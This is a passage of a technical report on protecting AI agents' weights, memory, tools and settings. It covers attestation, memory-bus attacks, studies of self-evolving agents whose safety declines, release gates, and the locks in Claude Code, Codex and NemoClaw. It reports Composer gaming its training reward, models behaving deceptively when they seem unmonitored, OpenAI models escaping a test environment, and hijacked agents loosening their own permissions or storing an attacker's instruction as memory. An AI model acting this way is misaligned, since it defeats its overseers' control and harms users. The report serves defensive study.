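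Jin and colleagues warn that the proof does not show that a response is safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. If it wrongly passed a response, the proof would still be valid. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail to find ways around it.

The agent is a further weakness, because it runs in the same environment as the guardrail and the hardware doesn't measure it. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands in that environment, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, not executable code. That would rule out an agent that writes and runs its own scripts, unless the scripts ran elsewhere.

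### New notes and old versions

A launch measurement covers only what was present at launch. Suppose the office agent starts on March 1 and saves a false account number for Harlow on March 3. A report from March 24 would have a new nonce and a valid signature, but its launch measurement would be the same as on March 1.

The broker could add every approved update to a runtime register. After three versions of a script, the register would contain

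H(H(H(0, version 1), version 2), version 3)

The verifier would need a list of the updates to recompute this value. A matching result would show which versions the broker had recorded and in what order, but not whether any of them was safe. If the agent retrained its model every week, someone would have to test the new weights each time before approving their digest, because an update can change the agent's behaviour in ways the digest doesn't reveal.

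The verifier also has to enforce a minimum version. Suppose version 7 of the payment tool has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. Version 7 still has a genuine signature, so a verifier that accepts any approved version will accept the flawed one. If version 8 turns out to be worse, the owner can reissue version 7's code as version 9 instead of lowering the minimum.

Hardware makers already do something similar for their own firmware. AMD derives the key that signs reports from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so that no one can pass off old firmware as new. But *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found a way for a cloud provider to convince a third party that a virtual machine was running on secure, up-to-date firmware when it wasn't. The paper proposed small design changes that would let third parties detect a move to a vulnerable machine.

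Attestation and disk encryption don't protect the firm's data from rollback. Suppose an agent controls the host and copies the payment tool's encrypted disk on Monday. On Tuesday, the owner removes a fraudulent supplier from the register. On Wednesday, the agent restores Monday's disk and restarts the virtual machine. The software is the same, so attestation succeeds, and the fraudulent supplier is back in the register. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent can restore the disk without reading it.

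The firm could prevent it with a counter on a machine the agent can't reach. Each change to the register would raise the counter by one, and the payment tool would reject a register whose number was lower than the counter's. The server that checks the attestation and releases the disk key would be a convenient place for the counter, because the virtual machine has to contact it at every restart.

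### Three attacks through the memory slot

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that two worked only with DDR4 memory, while the third worked with the newer DDR5. All three affected SGX, an earlier Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

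| Attack | Cost of the equipment | Memory | What it undermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of memory under Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Attestation for SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation for SGX and TDX; secrecy under SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM manipulates the signals between the processor and memory. KU Leuven, where some of its developers work, says the attack leaves no trace and requires only limited access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff at a data centre might have. WireTap only observes the signals, but SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that this is enough to extract a key used to sign attestations.

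*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends WireTap to current servers. These servers' processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value, and someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel.

The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign false reports for unprotected programs. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. These attacks undermine both the secrecy of a single machine and the signed reports that remote users rely on.

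The manufacturers replied that their products are not meant to prevent such attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM as a vulnerability, though it recommended a setting on newer chips that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also told customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no fixes for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

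The replies are consistent with what the companies had published. AMD's 2020 paper, for example, excluded attacks on the memory connection of a running machine. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use these environments to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine. Intel has indicated that it can't repair the encryption on existing processors with a software update. Some services have instead begun to check where a machine is, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers about the data centre.

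### What an agent could do without touching the hardware

An agent with only software access can't install a circuit board, so if the firm runs its payment tool on a server in a locked room, the agent would need a person to open the server. A dishonest host already has the server and controls its kernel, so it needs only the equipment. The attacks therefore matter much more to someone relying on a stranger's computer than to a firm protecting its own machine from its own agent.

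Software flaws are a more direct concern for the firm. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes one that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected virtual machine without physical access. An agent that had taken over the host might be able to do the same. AMD has released a fix for this flaw, and the firm should install such updates and refuse attestations from machines that lack them.

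An agent on the same machine could also try to learn the payment tool's secrets from side effects such as timing. AMD's paper says its hardware doesn't specifically prevent attacks through the processor's shared data structures, and advises programmers to write sensitive code that doesn't leak this way. Running the agent and the payment tool on separate machines would remove most of these opportunities.

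A physical attack on another machine could still help the agent if someone published a stolen attestation key. The agent could use the key to sign a false report, pose as the payment tool and request the disk key from the firm's server. If the server accepted reports from any genuine Intel processor, it would accept the false report until Intel revoked the stolen key. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors in known, secure places, which for this firm could mean the one in its own server.

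## Studies of agents that change their own tools and weights

Attestation can show which version of an agent's weights a machine loaded, but not whether that version behaves as safely as the previous one. That question arises each time an agent updates itself. Since 2025, several groups have measured how self-improvement affects agents' safety, mostly without an attacker, and safety fell in most of their tests.

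### Four parts that can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow, meaning the series of steps it follows. A self-evolving agent changes at least one of these, using the record of its past tasks and some feedback on them, such as a test result or a customer's rating. Each kind of change has a documented example:

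- Model: Absolute Zero has a model invent coding problems and then solve them. Software runs the code to check the answers, and training adjusts the weights accordingly.
- Memory: SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises strategies from its past attempts and reads them before new tasks.
- Tools: Voyager writes small programs for skills it has learned and reuses them later.
- Workflow: AFlow tries out different series of steps and keeps the one that scores best.

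*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* uses a stricter definition, which requires that the changes aim at improvement, last beyond the session and happen without a person approving each one. An office agent whose owner approves every new script would therefore not count as self-evolving.

### Safety before and after the changes

Shao and colleagues tested all four kinds of change. In the experiments below, nobody attacked the agents while they were changing. Harmful requests came only in the safety tests before and after the changes.

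| What changed | System and model | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Refused to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS 7B | Completed unsafe computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder 480B | Refused to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5 72B | Refused to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

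On a broader set of harmful requests, the four Absolute Zero models lost less, between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The decline was gradual and occurred even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training restored 3.25 of the 4.5 points that one model had lost.

SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising the kinds of steps it recently got wrong. Before this training, it refused to put a horrific picture into a video meant to frighten people, and afterward it complied. Some of the measured decline in safety may reflect greater skill, though. On a phishing page, the original agent got stuck after clicking a text box, while the retrained agent went on to click the dangerous button.

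SE-Agent's weights never changed, but its refusal rate fell by 45 points after three rounds of ordinary software repairs because it now read its own notes on how to succeed. In a second memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote a history of past cases and ratings by hand and gave it to seven models. The models then chose unsafe actions in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without the history. Some customer-service agents, for example, offered refunds that nobody had requested, because refunds had received good ratings.

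This kind of change can also be sudden. In a 100-round simulation, a service agent stayed stable until about round 60. Shortly before then, it granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds led to high ratings. A guard on the memory file would probably not have blocked the entry about this refund, because it accurately recorded a satisfied customer.

In the tool tests, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive, and later used it on an archive that might contain a file set to unpack into a sensitive system location. The tool would put each file wherever the archive specified. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5% of the second tasks the tool was flawed, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. A sandbox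 that let the tool write only to one folder would have contained the archive attack without fixing the tool.

AFlow's best workflow generated three answers and combined them in a step that favoured detailed answers. When the request was for malicious code, the most detailed answer tended to be the most harmful. An update broker that inspected this workflow would probably have approved it because it looked harmless.

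### Results on newer models

Many of these models are old or small, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The two teams overlap, so this was not a fully independent check.

Once they had the memories, ten of the 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted unsafely in at least 90% of the customer-service cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acted unsafely in customer service or in the other three fields. In the test of reused tools, the unsafe rate ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 56% to 76% for the older models. Safety reminders had uneven effects. One reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe sales decisions from 100% to 0%, but its unsafe rate in customer service stayed at 100%.

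Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the self-training or workflow tests. The large drops in refusals after self-training therefore come only from models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and they don't reliably predict the figures for a current leading model.

A good result on one test can also be misleading. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often. On a set of browser tasks, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done well in the other memory test, and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Adding the same amount of extra instructions instead of experience had little effect, so the longer input didn't explain the increase. The saved experience was mostly about how to get things done, with little about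 when to stop. Saving examples of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving agents with copies that couldn't change, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none, but this overstates the usual difference because the researchers had searched for cases in which only the evolving agent failed. Across all the tests they tried during that search, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%).

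Changes to tools and skills caused the most failures. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. But in the 720 selected tests, the evolving agents completed 47% of the tasks, compared with 36% for the copies, so an owner who measured only usefulness would have considered the updates an improvement.

Self-modification can make an agent more resistant to prompt injection. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instruction files. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. Fewer injections succeeded on each model, with the number falling from 16 to 10 on Qwen3-32B, for example. Many of the forum's popular posts were about security, which probably explains the improvement.

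### Most agents change text, not weights

Agents that change only text and tools appear much more common than agents that change weights. Das and colleagues call updates without retraining a popular choice, especially for agents that use a leading model through its developer's online service, where the user cannot access the weights. Hermes, an open-source agent, has a built-in review that writes new skills in the background.

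*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found the strongest evidence on memory. It describes updates to the model as a frontier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that production systems treat changing their own weights as out of scope for now.

Some products do learn from use, however. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions, and can release new weights as often as every five hours. The company runs the training and tests each version before release, so Composer doesn't control its own updates. But the weights change too often for anyone to study each version at length.

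Composer found ways to cheat during this training. The system originally discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team noticed the second behavior by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

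### A release process for new weights

The five protections can help control whether an update takes effect, who may commit it and which version runs. None of them can determine from the changed weights how the agent will behave, such as whether it will question a suspicious invoice or pay it.

But the owner can use the protections to build a release process. Suppose the firm wants the office agent to learn from a month of corrected invoices:

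1. The agent proposes training examples. It can't write to the weights or start the training.
2. A separate process with no network access trains a candidate version, and can write only to a folder for candidates.
3. Another process tests the candidate. Neither the agent nor the training process can read or change the tests.
4. If the candidate passes, the update broker signs a digest of the exact files that the process tested, with a version number.
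5. The harness loads only versions with a valid signature, into memory that stays read-only while the agent runs. Write-once storage preserves the earlier versions.

File permissions or capabilities can enforce the limits in the first three steps, and a trusted execution environment can protect the signing key. The signature should also cover the agent's instructions and tools, because they were tested with those weights and new weights might use an old tool in a new way. If the agent is to keep adding notes between releases, those notes have to stay outside the signature, and the memory results above show how much they can change.

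*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly recommends separating the power to propose a lasting update from the power to approve it. For example, a coding agent could be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit the security tests.

*AgentDevel* (2026) treats each change as a release candidate and looks for cases that the old version passed and the new one fails. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) rejects a new rule if it breaks anything that used to work, even if it improves other things. A drawback of its trials is that a rule has to be in force while the system measures its effect.

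*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested such a gate on a simpler system, a robot whose skills improved through training. The gate rejected all 12 deliberately worsened versions before deployment. A system that relied on rollback alone could react only after a bad version was in use.

Similar checks work for skills stored as text. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of saving skills on Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running the model MiniMax-M2.7. Some of the tasks were malicious, so this experiment did include an attacker. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in a later session with only harmless requests. On OpenClaw, checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent retrieved it cut the rate of that later harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

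### What the tests can miss

With a release process like this, the decision to run new weights is only as good as the tests. Rare faults are one difficulty. If a retrained office agent mishandles one invoice in 1,000, the probability that 300 random test invoices all miss the fault is

0.999<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.74

Repeated attempts make errors more likely. Suppose that a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If the training process submits 20 bad candidates, each facing new test cases, the probability that at least one passes is

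1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

Reusing the same test cases could be worse, because the training process could learn from each rejection how to pass the tests. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore requires that a candidate be frozen before it is tested on new cases, and divides the acceptable risk of error among all the candidates. To pass, a candidate must improve on at least one main objective by a set margin, lose no more than a set amount on any protected ability, and satisfy every mandatory rule, such as a limit on permissions.

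Lonkar measures losses in protected abilities against a fixed earlier version. If the tests compared each candidate only with the version before it, a rule that tolerated a one-point loss each week would allow a 20-point loss in 20 weeks.

The scores can be wrong too. Many of these studies use a language model as the judge, and an update that changes an agent's style might raise its scores without improving its work. In Lonkar's simulation, harmful updates got through because the judge scored some candidates too high. Lonkar proposes comparing the judge's score for every candidate with the result of a more trusted procedure, such as human review. Nobody has yet tried the full scheme on a real agent, and that much human review would be hard to fit into a five-hour release cycle.

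Tests also cover only the situations someone thought to include. In SEABench, a habit that was useful in one setting often caused harm in another. For example, some agents combined details from different contexts for one task, then saved that practice as a rule for all future tasks. Malicious code in a downloaded tool may also stay dormant until it receives a particular input.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that compared models' responses in a monitored evaluation and an apparently unmonitored deployment. Most showed no serious problem, but certain advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception. If retraining produced a deceptive agent, more tests of the same kind might not reveal it.

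The owner can limit the damage by giving a new version only a small share of the work at first and monitoring it. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the failures that involved tools and skills, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool.

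If a bad version gets through, the owner can reload the previous weights, provided that a protected copy exists. But *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* notes that changes to weights can't be rolled back precisely, the way a line of text can be deleted. The owner can't remove one bad lesson from the new version and keep the rest.

Reloading August's weights also leaves in place any notes and scripts that September's version wrote. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* found little evidence on how well systems repair such files, or on whether the harmful influence returns once the agent starts learning again.

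## What deployed agents lock, and the failures reported

A firm that buys a finished agent can't design its own release process from scratch, so it depends on which files the maker has locked and how firmly. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run on a developer's machine. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an existing agent, such as OpenClaw, inside a sandbox. The makers' documentation describes how these locks are meant to work, and researchers' case reports describe products that lacked one.

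### What the agent may write

Anthropic gives Claude Code an optional sandbox for shell commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar one for Codex, which is on by default. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* covers a sandbox around the whole agent. With Claude Code's sandbox switched on, the usual settings are:

| | Claude Code | Codex | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
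| Where commands may write | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders | Folders fixed when the operator creates the sandbox |
| What stays locked inside those folders | Settings, skills, the list of tool servers, and scripts that run automatically | The .git, .codex and .agents folders | Depends on the agent and on what the operator locks |
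| Network access | No sites until someone approves them | Off | Only listed addresses |
| What enforces the file limits | The operating system | The operating system | Landlock and the container |

Anthropic locks these files because a command that could edit them could give itself new permissions, or add a program that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. The only way to unlock any of them is to switch off the sandbox's file protection entirely, and the settings in a downloaded project can't do that.

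Claude Code also has a list of protected files, separate from the sandbox. Anthropic includes the folder where Claude saves plugins it has written for the user, because their code runs inside Claude Code, but exempts the agent's memory notes. An office agent built on Claude Code could therefore save a false account number for Harlow without the extra check that changing its settings would trigger.

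The list also leaves out CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic notes that these instructions don't change what Claude Code allows, so an agent couldn't give itself a permission by writing one there. But in the mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions, that model also reads CLAUDE.md, so a planted line might affect its decisions.

### Locks in the kernel and locks in the harness

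The operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox on each running command, whatever the model intended. But the sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. It also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file-editing tools run outside it, so the harness has to protect the settings from those tools.

In Manual mode, the harness asks the user before changing a protected file. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default for interactive sessions, the second model, the classifier, decides whether to allow the change. A third mode skips these checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment. When the harness asks about one change, the user can also approve all edits to the settings folder for the rest of the session.

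The classifier brings back the problem of a probabilistic trusted computing base. Anthropic reduces the risk by removing tool results from what Claude Code sends to the classifier, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

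Rules that the user states in conversation are weaker than settings. If the user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying a program, the classifier looks for that instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when the harness condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule, which ordinary software enforces, for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

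Some commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to run the command again without the sandbox. The user or the classifier usually decides, but the second attempt can go ahead automatically if the command already has permission. A user can also exempt a program from the sandbox. If that program is a script in the project folder, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access.

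A strict setting turns off these second attempts, though exempted programs still run outside the sandbox. Another setting prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox isn't available, instead of letting it run commands unprotected. Before version 2.1.285, a downloaded project could turn the second attempts back on even if the user had disabled them in their own settings.

Codex similarly separates the sandbox, which limits what commands can do, from the policy that determines when Codex must ask for approval. Users can have a reviewer model answer these requests, and it checks for lasting weakening of security, among other things. But it reviews only actions that already need approval, so a harmful change to an ordinary project file goes through without review. Codex protects a project's .codex folder only if the folder already exists. OpenAI offers an option that removes both the sandbox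 and the approvals, but advises against using it.

Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. The file-editing tools would then face the same outer limits as shell commands. The owner would still have to make the settings read-only inside the container, since the agent might otherwise be able to edit them.

### Is NemoClaw's configuration locked?

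According to NVIDIA, the operator can change NemoClaw's network rules and choice of model while the agent runs, but must recreate the sandbox to change the file layout or the limits on processes. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, NemoClaw blocks the request and asks the operator. An approval lasts through restarts until someone deletes the sandbox, so permission for a single download can remain for months.

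Some network rules apply only to particular programs. NemoClaw uses the kernel to identify the program making a request, then compares the program's digest with an earlier one. An agent that replaced an approved program would therefore lose the access that program had. But if the rule approves the Python interpreter, a script the agent wrote would probably get the same access as one the owner had reviewed, because the interpreter's digest hasn't changed.

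NVIDIA's descriptions of the configuration lock seem to conflict. *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent*, a promotional page from June 2026, calls OpenClaw's configuration folder immutable and says that even a hijacked agent can't relax its own policy. It cites the company's security guide. But *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* says an operator can change the lock while the agent runs, using commands on the host machine. A preview of *Understand Filesystem Controls* refers to a "mutable-default posture", in which the sandbox's own user can write to the folders the lock would protect. Some folders stay writable even after the operator applies the lock.

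These pages may describe different versions. Nothing in them implies that the agent can remove the lock, since the commands run outside its sandbox. But an owner who read only the promotional page might not realise they have to turn the lock on. Owners should test their own installation by trying to overwrite, replace and delete the configuration from the agent's user account, since some of the locks Chen and colleagues tested stopped only overwriting.

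Test results for NemoClaw are less encouraging than its documentation. Niu and colleagues ran 60 attacks on memory and configuration with each of five models. On average, 53% succeeded on NemoClaw and 56% on ordinary OpenClaw. They tested a version from March 2026, and the only protection they credited it with was running the gateway and the tools under separate users, so the result may not apply to the current release. Their full set of 406 attacks also used a simulated version of Google's online services, so NemoClaw's network rules probably had little chance to help.

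The same tests included SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with more defences. It audits the agent's memory and can restore earlier copies, but these features lowered the success rate of the attacks they target by only about one percentage point. SeClaw did better by accepting fewer kinds of settings, which made six of the ten configuration attacks impossible. Niu and colleagues conclude that a product can include and run a defence without stopping the attacks it was designed for.

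### Two agents that stored the wrong thing

Two of the 11 attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues review changed the agent's self-state.

The first failure involved Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking. An outsider who hijacked the agent could make it loosen these restrictions and then run unauthorised code on the developer's machine. Like Tymshare's compiler, Amp had permission to write to a file that it didn't need to change for its task.

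A lock on that file would have addressed the problem directly if it covered every tool Amp could write with. It would also have interfered little with Amp's work, because an agent rarely needs to change its permissions to fix a bug. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend making such files immutable to the agent and requiring a person to approve any change. They don't report what Sourcegraph did.

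In the second case, ChatGPT's Mac app, which can save memories about its user, stored an attacker's instruction as a memory. The instruction remained in effect in later conversations, so the app kept sending the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled.

A lock wouldn't suit this case, because the memory feature exists to save new information. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend checking each memory before the app stores it, or at least suggesting it to the user instead of saving it automatically. That would make the app's memory work like an update broker, with the user deciding what to accept. Labels like ClawMMU's could also have marked the memory as coming from outside, so that it couldn't authorise sending anything.

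OpenAI deployed a fix that checks web addresses before ChatGPT connects to them, which makes it harder to send data out. This limits the damage from a bad memory but doesn't stop the app from storing one. A check on web addresses wouldn't help if an office assistant saved a false account number for Harlow, because the payment would go through the firm's usual bank.

Both cases show that a shipped product can fail in this way and that a particular protection was missing at the time, but they can't show how often this happens. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the 11 cases to illustrate different kinds of weakness, so finding self-state in two of them doesn't mean that 18% of attacks involve it.

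Case reports also leave out the attempts that a lock stopped. Suppose 1,000 hijacked agents tried to edit their settings last year and two succeeded. The public might hear about those two, but it would hear the same thing if only two agents had tried and both had succeeded. The lock would have stopped 99.8% of attempts in the first case and none in the second.

Documentation lists the locks but doesn't include counts of what they stopped. An owner could collect some of these numbers. Codex, for example, can log every approval or refusal of a tool call, although this logging is off by default. Someone would still have to work out which refused calls were attacks and which were ordinary work.

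### The service that an agent is allowed to reach

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment through a flaw in the one service they were allowed to reach, according to Alhindi. The environment had a boundary, but a flaw in the software that implements a boundary can let a process out.

Commercial agents depend on similar software. Claude Code's sandbox sends all permitted traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed sites. By default, the proxy relies on the site name the command gives it and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a command could reach sites that aren't on the list. NemoClaw's gateway can inspect individual requests to some addresses, but for others it checks only the address, the port and the program. Codex also has a proxy, but the user has to turn it on separately. If they allow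 network access without it, commands can connect anywhere.

These programs, like the kernel, are part of the trusted computing base. The owner has to update them and make sure the agent can't change their rules. A second boundary, such as a firewall on another machine, would still limit the agent if the first one failed.

Makers can also limit what an agent could take with it if it escaped. NemoClaw normally keeps the keys for its model provider outside the sandbox. Codex's cloud version uses the owner's passwords and keys only while it sets up the project, then removes them before the agent starts. Even if the agent found a flaw in the container, those secrets would no longer be inside.
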